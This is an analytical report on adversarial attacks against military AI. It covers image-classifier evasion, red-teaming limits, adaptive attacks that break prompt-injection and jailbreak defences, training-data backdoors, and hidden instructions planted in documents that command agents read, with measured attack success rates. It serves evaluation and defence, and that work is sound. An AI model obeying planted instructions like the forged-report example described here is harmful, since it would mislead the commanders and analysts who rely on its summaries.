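Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, went further and proved a result that covers even a classifier that labels every ordinary picture correctly. They treat each picture as a point in a cube with one dimension for every number in the picture. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. If a region fills less than half of a high-dimensional cube, most points in it lie near its edge, and a small change can push them across. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*,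 restate the result with a misprint corrected. The probability that a random picture of a given class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε is at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U measures how tightly the pictures of that class cluster. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole cube and grows as they occupy less of it. In their illustrations, Shafahi and colleagues use a change of size 10, which makes the factor that multiplies U about 10^−138. Adversarial examples are then practically certain unless U is enormous.

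For real pictures, however, U is probably enormous. If the pictures in a class use only half the range of each of their 3,072 numbers and are spread evenly over that half, U is 2^3,072, or about 10^925. The formula then gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues knew about this limitation and called the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how one measures the size of a change.

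They also considered letting the classifier return "don't know". This can avoid false labels, but an attacker can then alter pictures so that they get that result. This would often be enough to hide a truck from the truck recogniser, since the enemy only needs the truck not to be labelled as one.

Other proofs rest on different assumptions. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018), Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi assumed that a smooth process generates the pictures from random numbers, and derived limits on the robustness of every classifier. They also proved that some small changes fool several different classifiers, so an enemy may not need a copy of the model to fool it. The 2025 paper *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* extends the geometric argument to image networks with random settings.

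The most direct check of these assumptions on real pictures is a recent study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who used photographs of vegetable seeds and food, along with AI-generated images, to estimate how much of the space of possible pictures each class fills. The classes were tightly bunched, and more so at higher resolution, so the proofs do not apply to them. Pal and colleagues had earlier shown that a robust classifier can exist if the classes are bunched tightly enough and lie far enough apart. Nobody knows whether real classes lie far enough apart.

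In practice, across 192 trained networks, including some with defences, the researchers still generally needed smaller changes to fool the network as the resolution went up. For one model that sorted pictures of seeds, the distortion needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures fell about tenfold between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and this gap also shrank as the resolution went up. This adds to the danger from an enemy who wants a particular error, such as a bus being labelled as a military truck.

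Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest that models' classes are far too broad. Real photographs of cats vary in perhaps 20 independent ways. The pictures that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" vary in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 ways, and most of them look like noise to a person. If a network's "cat" region fills that much of the space of possible pictures, every picture of a truck is close to it. Among 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, as the theory predicts, but even the most robust ones accepted far more pictures than a person would. This is a correlation, and they call their explanation a hypothesis.

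Nobody has proved that adversarial examples are unavoidable for real images, but more than a decade of work has not eliminated them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the main cause is the data or the design of the networks. An authority that has to certify a system now should assume that the system's model has these weaknesses. High-resolution cameras may make the problem worse.

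Most of this research concerns small changes. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a model's "robust risk" by finding the worst small change to each clean example and then averaging the results. A good score on this measure is more useful than ordinary accuracy, but it is still an average over the pictures somebody collected, and it covers only changes up to a fixed size, which an army can exceed by repainting a whole truck.

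### How distance and ignorance limit an enemy

The main objection is that such attacks are hard to carry out in practice. A researcher can change every pixel of a stored picture, but an enemy has to paint a real truck without knowing where the camera will be. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied this problem for the Department of Defense in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). In its scenario, American forces use cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic to search for a valuable enemy object. AI systems search the data, and people check what the systems find. The enemy tries to hide the object and has no access to American computers.

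The team drove a Jeep around a desert property and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns designed to confuse recognition software. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the three models they used. When they added the patterns to stored pictures, detection fell almost to zero. In the drone footage, the patterns disrupted detection at about 100 feet, where the software identified the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer capture the patterns clearly, and they stopped working.

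An aircraft watching from many kilometres away would see even less. The researchers estimate that a pattern would then have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big for anything that moves. They also mention camera angle, lighting and partial cover as obstacles, but their results depend mainly on height.

This is strong evidence against one kind of attack on one kind of system. The evidence is weaker for a small attack drone, which flies to within metres of the truck, although by then the drone may only be following a target it has already chosen. Broad stripes over a whole vehicle should also stay visible from farther away than a finely detailed print. One model, trained on satellite pictures, often labelled even the unaltered Jeep a building.

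The researchers calculate that, if errors in different frames are uncorrelated, a model fooled in 99% of video frames would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is often enough to track it. They acknowledge this assumption in a note. But a truck's paint is the same in every frame, so if the model misses the truck in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, and the real gap between detections could be much longer. The bound from 10,000 clean trials also depends on independence, so it would not hold if an enemy painted a whole fleet alike.

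Not knowing the model hindered attackers less than distance did. The team trained a simple network to sort small pictures into ten classes with 73% accuracy. An attacker with an exact copy of the network reduced this to 8%. Another attacker had no copy, guessed the design wrong and used separately gathered training pictures, but still reduced accuracy to 18% by building a substitute network and attacking that. When the attacker's training pictures were also blurred, accuracy was 20%. The network was weak and the attacker could alter every pixel, so these numbers do not carry over to a fielded system. They still suggest that secrecy alone is poor protection, although it forces the enemy to put effort into its own data and models.

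The researchers also recommend combining several sensors, since a printed pattern doesn't affect radar. This is good advice, but they warn that a simple majority vote among the sensors may not be enough. They cite a crash that involved no enemy, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had radar, a laser scanner and a camera, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before impact. Each time, it discarded the record of the pedestrian's movement, so it could not predict that their paths would cross.

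### Static, slow speech and radar reflectors

The RAND team concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are less dangerous to American forces than academic research implies, partly because an enemy often has cheaper methods that work better. That is a good reason not to worry too much about printed patterns, but it doesn't justify trusting a test record that leaves out the cheaper methods.

The comparison is clearest for intercepted speech. The team tested speaker-identification software on recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers, comparing a carefully computed disturbance with simple changes that anyone could make. For radar, they simulated a metal reflector about a foot wide at the centre of each vehicle.

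| What the attacker did | Knowledge of a model needed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added a computed disturbance to speech | Full | 82% | 70% |
| Made the recording quieter | None | 82% | 75% |
| Added ordinary static | None | 82% | 56% |
| Lowered the sampling rate and quality | None | 82% | 32% |
| Put a reflector on each vehicle | None | 57% | 32% |

The speech scores are the share of speakers identified correctly. The radar score combines finding a vehicle with naming its type, so it is not comparable with the others. The speech comparison may also understate the effect of the computed disturbance, which was designed to fool software that transcribes speech but was tested on software that identifies speakers. However, the disturbance failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, whereas static is common on real radio links.

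Even so, two of the three crude changes to speech did more damage than the computed one. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10% reduced accuracy considerably, according to Zhang and colleagues, and a human listener would not notice the change. An enemy could do this without stealing a model or needing a mathematician. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019) describes an experiment with an even simpler change, in which rotating a revolver in a scene caused a vision system to classify it as a mousetrap.

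Such results matter for the statistical argument because the enemy does not have to find the worst possible input. If the enemy can produce an input on which the model often fails, the worst case is at least that bad. Lowering the sampling rate of speech raised the failure rate from 18% to 68%, so the highest failure rate over everything an enemy could transmit is at least 68%. A test on clean recordings would have missed this, however many recordings it used.

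The study also left out decoys, such as those that Russia launches at Ukraine, and attacks through computer networks. Its conclusion that hiding objects with computed patterns is hard may therefore be right yet provide little evidence about the total danger from enemy-made inputs.

Testers can guess many crude measures in advance, which helps the defender. Static and reflectors are easy to add to a trial, and the model can learn to handle some of them. After the RAND team retrained its radar model on vehicles with reflectors, the model's score rose from 32% to 56%, almost its original level. But someone has to know about the reflectors before the model can be retrained, and nothing alerts anyone when the software misses a truck.

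## Why can a state's own red team not stand in for the enemy?

Armies use red teams to discover tricks such as reflectors and stripes before an enemy uses them. The team tries to make the system fail, engineers repair the faults it finds, and the authority certifies the repaired version. This process is good for finding faults but poor for predicting how the system will perform against an enemy, mainly because the enemy can study the repaired version and then plan its attack.

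### Who moves last

Suppose a red team attacks the truck recogniser for three months. It finds 20 paint patterns that hide a truck, the engineers retrain the model on all of them, and the team then fails to find another. The authority certifies this version and the army fields it. If the enemy recovers a crashed drone, it gets a model on which those 20 patterns no longer work, and it can spend its time looking for patterns that do, without needing to know what the red team tried.

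By the end of the three months, the engineers have fitted the model to the red team's methods, which is partly why the team fails to find a twenty-first pattern. An enemy with different methods may find the model about as easy to fool as the red team did on its first day.

Once someone notices that trucks are getting through, the defender can respond by retraining the model. But the certificate then applies to a version the army no longer uses. The new version needs its own tests, and the enemy can study it too.

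### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Computer scientists have gone through this sequence many times, because they publish their defences and other researchers then attack them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against adversarial examples from a leading machine-learning conference. The inventors of each defence had claimed that it resisted an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

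To fool a model, such an attacker normally calculates how changing each pixel would affect the model's output, then alters the picture accordingly. Seven of the nine defences relied on spoiling this calculation. The model could still be fooled, but the usual search no longer found the alterations that would do it. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Four of the defences, used alone, had an accuracy of zero on the attacked pictures. They also pointed out that a defender has to show that no method of attack works, because an attacker needs only one.

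In 2017, almost nobody who proposed a defence tested it with adaptive attacks, which are meant to be designed against that particular defence. By 2020 nearly everyone did, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose 13 recent defences and broke all of them, using only techniques that other researchers already knew. Many inventors had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that succeeded were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors, and all accepted that the attacks worked except one group, which did not reply.

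People can set out to play the adaptive attacker and still do it badly. The errors that Tramèr and colleagues describe are mostly errors of method, which a red team's independence alone would not correct. An independent team might still try harder than inventors, who have an interest in seeing their defence survive.

The same thing then happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to do what its makers have forbidden. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Two defences that add wording to the model's instructions had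 let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the new ones. PIGuard, a filter, did somewhat better but still failed 71% of the time.

The original tests had mostly used lists of known attacks, or general-purpose search programs with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues used programs that repeatedly proposed a text, observed what the defended model did with it, and revised the text. They set no tight limit on computing power, and some of the programs could also see a filter's confidence scores. An enemy who leaves a false report for an intelligence system to find will usually get no such feedback and may never learn whether the report had any effect. The 90% figure therefore does not predict battlefield results. The study is more useful for showing how much two tests of the same defence can differ when the second tester has studied it.

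### Results from 2026

Some newer defences have done better. They put fixed rules around the model rather than trying to recognise malicious text. The rules block certain actions, such as sending a file to a stranger, whatever the model has read. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, warn that researchers have again tested these defences mainly on attacks that predate them. They ran an adaptive test on one such defence, Progent, which cut the attacker's success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one handwritten attack, and Narisetty and colleagues say that a stronger automated attack remains untried.

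*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports more uneven results for a guard program facing attackers who could adapt to its final version. The guard cut the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%, but in the most difficult category the rate fell only from 53.3% to 43.3%. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), adaptive attackers beat both fixed defences tested. The paper's explanation is that attackers learn from every attempt while the defence stays the same.

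Adaptive attackers don't always win, then, and rules about actions look harder to beat than filters. But such rules offer little help to the truck recogniser, because when it misses a truck, it takes no action that a rule could block. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews more than a decade of defences for image models and finds none that works on large models, comes with a proof and also holds up well in practice.

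The effort needed to attack has changed more than the quality of the defences. Adaptive attacks can now be automated, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they "cannot be automated" because an expert had to study each defence individually. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents worked to improve on more than 30 published attack methods. Their best method succeeded every time against the larger version of Meta SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The agents developed it on unrelated models, but running it still required full access to the target.

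Agents are less reliable when they have to break a defence from its published code. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) set this task for image defences. *Claudini* reports that the best agents broke 21% of the real defences and 75% of those written as exercises.

OpenAI has gone further and trained a model to attack other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe how it practised against many defending models while they were learning to resist it. The model found working attacks on every earlier model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and it succeeded more often than human contestants had in scenarios from a public competition. Only nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found that people outperformed their search program, with a combined success rate of 100% compared with the program's 69% on the same set of cases.

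A state's red team can and should use tools like these. The enemy can use them too, and will run them on the version the red team has already approved.

### What each side knows

A red team knows its own system from the inside, but it knows the enemy's equipment only from intelligence. It can paint a truck with any pattern it likes, but it can't reproduce a jammer that nobody has captured or a decoy that the enemy has not yet launched. The enemy knows its own equipment but has to learn about the system it is attacking.

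An attacker who knows little about a target may still defeat it before long. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, runs the model twice, the second time with a hidden substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs lead to the same action. It depends on the attacker not knowing about the second run. An attacker who didn't know about it still succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had read the published description succeeded 95% of the time. The RAND experiment with a substitute network supports the same conclusion.

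In a long war, the enemy also learns from wreckage, as the Russian volunteers did with the Hornet. The red team learns about the enemy's equipment mostly when the enemy uses it, and the enemy holds some back until it matters most.

### Weapons kept for the war

A radar may have frequencies or pulse patterns that its crew never transmits in peacetime, so that nobody can record them and prepare a jammer. Electronic-warfare officers call these wartime reserve modes. The American military also applies the term to communications, navigation aids, weapons and countermeasures. Such modes work best if the other side first meets them in battle. A red team can imitate an enemy's signals only if its own side has recorded them, so its trials will leave out the enemy's reserve modes.

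In the Second World War, Britain held back a surprise of this kind for more than a year because commanders feared that German bombers would copy it against British radar. By 1942, British scientists had found that strips of metal-coated paper, cut to suit the wavelength of German radar and dropped in bundles from aircraft, filled the radar screens with false echoes. The Royal Air Force first used the strips, code-named Window, in a raid on Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July 1943, and lost 12 of 791 bombers, a much smaller share than usual.

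German engineers had also tested foil strips, but the Luftwaffe's leaders restricted the work for fear that the British would hear of it, which left the radar crews unprepared. A German red team could therefore have known about the attack without being allowed to try it on those crews. Within months of the British using the strips, German night fighters had new tactics and a radar on a wavelength that the strips did not match.

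An enemy who has found a way to deceive an AI system must choose when to use it. If the defender can retrain its model within weeks, a deceptive paint pattern is worth most on the first day of its use, so it makes sense to save it for an important operation. The absence of such attacks in peacetime, or even in the early months of a war, is therefore weak evidence that the enemy cannot carry them out.

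### SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to build a red team that comes closer to a real enemy. Its SABER programme focuses on self-driving ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. The programme's web page, *SABER*, states that the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

Nathaniel Bastian, the army lieutenant colonel who manages the programme, likewise told prospective bidders in March 2025 that attacks aimed at AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) attributes this to the limits of earlier research rather than to the difficulty of such attacks on a battlefield. Most demonstrations came from laboratories where the researchers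 controlled all the data and could see inside the model, so nobody knew how well the attacks would work elsewhere. Russia's striped trucks appeared a year after Bastian's statement, but without a measured effect they do not settle whether such attacks work on a battlefield.

SABER combines physical tricks, attacks on the AI itself, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. In one of Bastian's examples, electronic warfare cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and false sensor data then mislead the software that has taken over. An army that added AI to protect its drones against jamming would be exposed to this combination. Testing the jamming and the false data separately might reveal nothing, because the software would receive good data in the jamming test and the operator would correct the software in the false-data test.

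The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make a drone fail its mission. DARPA scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to one. A higher R means a more effective team. With equal weights, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5) with little time and cost (T = C = 0.1) scores about 4.3. An attack that cuts the speed to a tenth (P = 0.1) but requires much more time and cost (T = C = 0.6) scores about 2.3.

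That ranking makes sense for predicting what most opponents would try first, but an enemy that badly needs to stop a convoy might well use the costly attack. The score also measures progress from the team's own starting point, with a target of 40% improvement by the fourth experiment. Because the formula doesn't compare the team with a real enemy, a team could reach that target and still be far behind one.

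The work seems to be at an early stage. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. In May, Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from the exercises. It may never publish them in full, since much of the work is secret and contractors need its approval to publish anything.

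### Time, money and the test range

Each SABER experiment lasts at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), and the whole programme was planned for 24 months. But an enemy can keep attacking a system for as long as it stays in service.

An attacker's success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 in which the success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 63% with a hundred. A red team with time for only one attempt per scenario would have reported 4.7%.

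Public competitions give some idea of what a larger effort finds. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to break 13 language models for a share of $40,000. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. For each model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the contestants were running out of ideas.

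Many of those successes reused one strategy in different scenarios, so they do not represent thousands of separate weaknesses. The contestants also knew more about their targets than an enemy normally would, and they could see how a model responded before submitting an attack. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest with 22 models in which contestants had similar help. Even so, a red team that stops after a fixed number of days will usually stop while it is still finding attacks.

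Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. A state can't easily recruit such people if it doesn't know who they are, and it may not be able to clear them for secret work. SABER's field experiments take place on site and require a security clearance, which rules out most people who might join an open contest from home.

Spending more also helps an attacker find more attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for some of its largest training runs of that type, and it succeeded in far more scenarios than an ordinary OpenAI model given the same task. SABER's two announced contracts total less than $8 million, although there may be others. An enemy that must fool one type of drone to protect its supply lines could reasonably spend much more than that.

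Test ranges also restrict what a red team can do. Jamming satellite navigation can disturb civil aircraft many kilometres away, so testers have to limit its power, area and duration. They cannot shell the drone's operators while the operators are judging whether a mark on the screen is a truck. Few testers could afford to launch hundreds of drones in a night, as Russia has done. In March 2025, Bastian told bidders that the Pentagon had no test ground where a red team could combine physical, digital and computer-network attacks on AI, and no proper guidelines for certifying such a team.

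### Shared assumptions

Red teams and builders often come from the same profession, read the same research and work from the same intelligence reports, so the testers may well overlook whatever the builders have overlooked. For example, Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had been "overly focused on the model". An enemy can also tamper with the surroundings, sensors, data links or stored data, but a team whose contract covers only the model would have no reason to try.

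SABER covers more of the system, but its scope is also limited. In its answers to bidders, DARPA excludes language models and computer attacks on command posts, and lets bidders assume that the vehicles work alone and not in swarms. It also excludes techniques classified above SECRET, so the red team, like the Luftwaffe's engineers, may have to leave some of its own side's best ideas out of the test. These limits are reasonable for a two-year programme, but an enemy need not respect them.

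Using the same red team to help train a system and then to help judge it introduces another shared assumption. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red both to make GPT-5.6 more robust and to measure its robustness. They also tested on scenarios outside the training set, which reduces the problem, but they note that models can adapt to the particular attacks in their training data and remain vulnerable to others. An army that wants an independent judgement would need a second red team whose attacks the engineers have never seen, and it could use that team's findings as a fresh test only once.

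### What a failed attack proves

Red teams are still useful. Against kinds of attack that both sides know, a red team with full access to the model may well be stronger than the enemy. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) found that most research on attacking AI assumes unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But the same chapter says that an attacker may be able to develop an attack on a more accessible model and then use it against the protected one.

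The builder's side can also run tests that outsiders cannot. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that uses probes introduced during training, and reports weaknesses that the standard tests had missed in several defences. An enemy who took no part in the training could not run that audit.

Fixing what a red team finds can have a lasting effect. Adversarial training, one of the nine defences from 2018, searched for new attacks throughout the model's training and taught the model to resist each one. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove its inventors' claims, and the model still classified 47% of attacked pictures correctly. That is poor for a weapon, but the same attackers had cut the accuracy of several other defences to zero. The model best resisted the kind of change used in its training. Similarly, if fixes stop the first 20 patterns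 from working, an enemy must spend more time and money to find a twenty-first.

A successful attack by a red team proves that the system has a fault, but not that an enemy with less access could exploit it. A failed attack proves much less, since it can at most, as Nasr and colleagues put it, "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Suppose ten people with full access to the truck recogniser spend three months painting trucks and cannot hide one. The authority may conclude that an enemy who uses similar paint, knows less about the model and has no more time will probably fail against this version. A commander could act on that conclusion, but the result is not evidence about decoys or false satellite signals, and it becomes weaker once the enemy has better tools or the engineers change the model. The authority also cannot use the 3/n rule to calculate a failure rate from the team's failed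 attempts, because neither the team nor the enemy picks its attempts at random.

For some attacks, even a long and skilful red-team effort supports almost no conclusion. The National Academies state that the Air Force's test process "cannot test for all potential cyber breaches of AI models". They also call it intractable to test a model against every possible backdoor trigger. A red team would find a backdoor in the truck recogniser only if it happened to paint the right mark on a truck.

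## What can an enemy do through the documents and data a system reads?

An enemy may be able to plant a backdoor in a model by supplying some of its training data, and may also supply some of the reports that the finished system reads. Language models that summarise intelligence or draft plans are exposed to both risks. They may also follow instructions that an enemy has written into a report, whereas a truck recogniser cannot take instructions from paint.

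Text from an enemy can change the task a language model carries out, whereas a misleading pattern or a false radio signal can make a sensor system give a wrong answer while it still performs its intended task. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one string of words. Training teaches it to follow some parts and use others as information, but nothing in the software marks a firm boundary between them. Programmers had a similar problem with databases, when attackers typed commands into web forms, and largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate them for language models.

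A document can pass every check on its format and still change what the system does. Suppose an army's software accepts a patrol report only if it has a valid date, a valid grid reference and at most 500 characters of free text. A report can meet all three requirements and still contain a hidden instruction in its free text. Richard and colleagues make the same point about checks on syntax, data type and permitted range. A filter could look for suspicious instructions, but it can't remove every sentence that gives an order, because military documents are full of legitimate orders.

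### False reports, hidden instructions and corrupted training data

An enemy can leave behind a forged supply list that exaggerates its fuel stocks. If a model summarises the list accurately, a test would not count this as a fault, because the model has done what its makers promised. Intelligence staffs compare sources to detect forgeries, and software can do the same, but an enemy may plant several forgeries that agree with one another.

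A hidden instruction can make the system mishandle true documents. If the forged list also contains an instruction to ignore aerial photographs of a certain depot, the summary may leave out genuine evidence. Comparing sources then helps much less, because the model comparing them is following the enemy's instruction.

An enemy can corrupt a model's training data months or years before the corruption takes effect in a war. If the corrupted data create a backdoor, searching the documents in use for hidden instructions would not reveal it, because the phrase that triggers it can look harmless.

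### Inputs that no tester listed

Richard and colleagues published their study of AI agents in military command in August 2026. They screened 26 public documents and extracted 240 testing practices, counting a practice only if the source made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. The practices cover eight subjects, from basic performance to security and teamwork with people. The researchers also interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the methods depend on, all of which AI agents weaken.

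| What established test methods assume | Why an AI agent may not fit |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort the system's behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Testers can specify the inputs when they design the test | The agent chooses what to look up |
| The connected databases and tools are known before use | Others may be connected after certification |
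| Repeated trials come from one stable process | A small early difference changes every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes while its software stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Results for the parts carry over to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no specification defines |
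| A person can follow the system and step in | The agent may work too fast, or on too many things at once |

The assumption about inputs matters most when an enemy is present. Testers choose every picture shown to a truck recogniser, but an agent fetches much of the material it uses to answer the questions they set. They can limit which sources it consults, but they have less control over what those sources will contain when the agent reads them.

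In the researchers' maritime example, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea and air around a group of warships from ship radar, aircraft, submarine sonar and allied reports. When it finds a gap in the picture, it decides which source to query next. If it had 20 sources and queried five different ones in turn, there would be about 1.9 million possible sequences, without counting the different things each source might report.

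Test results are also harder to interpret because the agent can choose which sources to consult. Suppose the testers jam one radar to see how this affects the picture, and the agent responds by consulting the allied reports more often. If the picture then contains an error, the cause could be the jamming or the reports, because the test unintentionally changed how much the agent used them.

An enemy could exploit this by planting false ship positions in an allied reporting feed that the agent rarely consults, then jamming the radar so that the agent turns to that feed. Testing the two attacks separately might reveal no problem, as with a drone that loses its radio link and then receives false data.

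The false positions might also outlast the feed. In the example, the agent passes its picture from one watch to the next, mixing sensor observations with its own inferences, and the new officer cannot tell them apart. Deleting the planted report might not remove the conclusions the agent drew from it. Because no software has changed, nothing would prompt a new test under current practice.

Richard and colleagues give no failure rates, but their conclusion about inputs needs little experimental support. If the agent picks its sources during use and an enemy can write to some of them, testers cannot list every input beforehand.

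### Agent Network

The United States is building a system of this kind, Agent Network, for its commanders. The Department of War unveiled it on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents are to present their options "within seconds". Agent Network builds on the software company Palantir's work for the Maven Smart System, which American commanders already use. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven.

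The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the project with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. CDAO describes the project's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. CDAO plans to deploy the first targeting agents within the project's first year.

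According to the announcement, Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself, and commanders remain in charge of every decision. This safeguard protects less well against planted text than against paint on a vehicle. An operator watching a drone's video can see a striped truck, but a commander choosing between three options sees the agents' conclusions, and a unit the agents left out will not appear in any of the options. Someone could check the original documents, but if that takes an hour, the commander loses most of the speed the system was built to provide.

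The Department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published any test results or named the language models involved. The public therefore does not know how often the agents would follow an instruction in an enemy's document.

Most of what is known comes from civilian models doing civilian work, such as handling email or writing code, but the American military uses many of the same products. Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) reported in March that Google's Gemini agents would start on unclassified networks, with classified ones to follow. CDO Magazine reports that more than 1.3 million people have used the Pentagon's own AI platform and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it within five months. A military version may be better protected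 than the public one, and its network is harder for an outsider to reach, but an enemy can rent the public version and practise on it.

### How often current models obey planted text

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports some of the best results so far against hidden instructions. Gray Swan, a security company, tested the model on 37 scenarios using 1,804 attacks collected from its public contests. The attacks were meant to make the model leak private data, destroy files or move money. Attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15.

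Most models from other companies did far worse. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against the most resistant of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The Claude models had none of Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, although other safety filters were active and sometimes passed the task to an older model.

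The rate depended heavily on the type of task. With 15 attempts, the rate for Fable 5.1 was zero when the model called other programs directly and 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person would. An army that applied the 1.0% average to a screen-operating agent would underestimate the rate by a factor of about four.

All these rates depend on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives an earlier Gray Swan rate of 2.0% with 15 attempts for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model, and Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 2.8% to 6.5%. Between the two reports, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the reported results, which probably explains much of the rise, although the test set-up also changed in other ways.

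Anthropic reports results only for models that the contestants had not targeted, because attacks usually work best on the models they were written for. This makes the comparison between companies fairer, but it also means that the 1.0% figure comes from attacks written for other models, whereas an enemy in a long war would write attacks for the model it faces.

The best models, at least, are clearly getting better at resisting prompt injection. In late 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that an attacker with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against Anthropic's strongest model on this measure at the time. Opus 5, working in a web browser with Anthropic's protections, later resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. Even if the 3/n rule applied to attacks, 129 clean trials would only show that the failure rate is below about 2.3%.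 OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### What a rate of 1% means in a war

Suppose that each planted document has a 1% chance of making an intelligence system follow its hidden instruction. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n planted documents works is

1 − 0.99^n

If each planted document has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 63% with 100 documents and 95% with 300. A system that reads 10,000 documents a day might easily take in 100 from the enemy. It would then follow an enemy instruction about once a day on average, and almost certainly at least once a week. At Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1%, the enemy would need ten times as many documents for the same result, which is still feasible if they cost almost nothing to write.

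The chances are not independent, though. If they were, the 4.7% success rate for one attempt against Opus 4.5 would have risen to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Probably some tasks resist nearly every attempt, while others fail after a few. An enemy that plants 1,000 copies of the same text would still get ten successes on average, but in any one attack almost all the copies might work, or none might.

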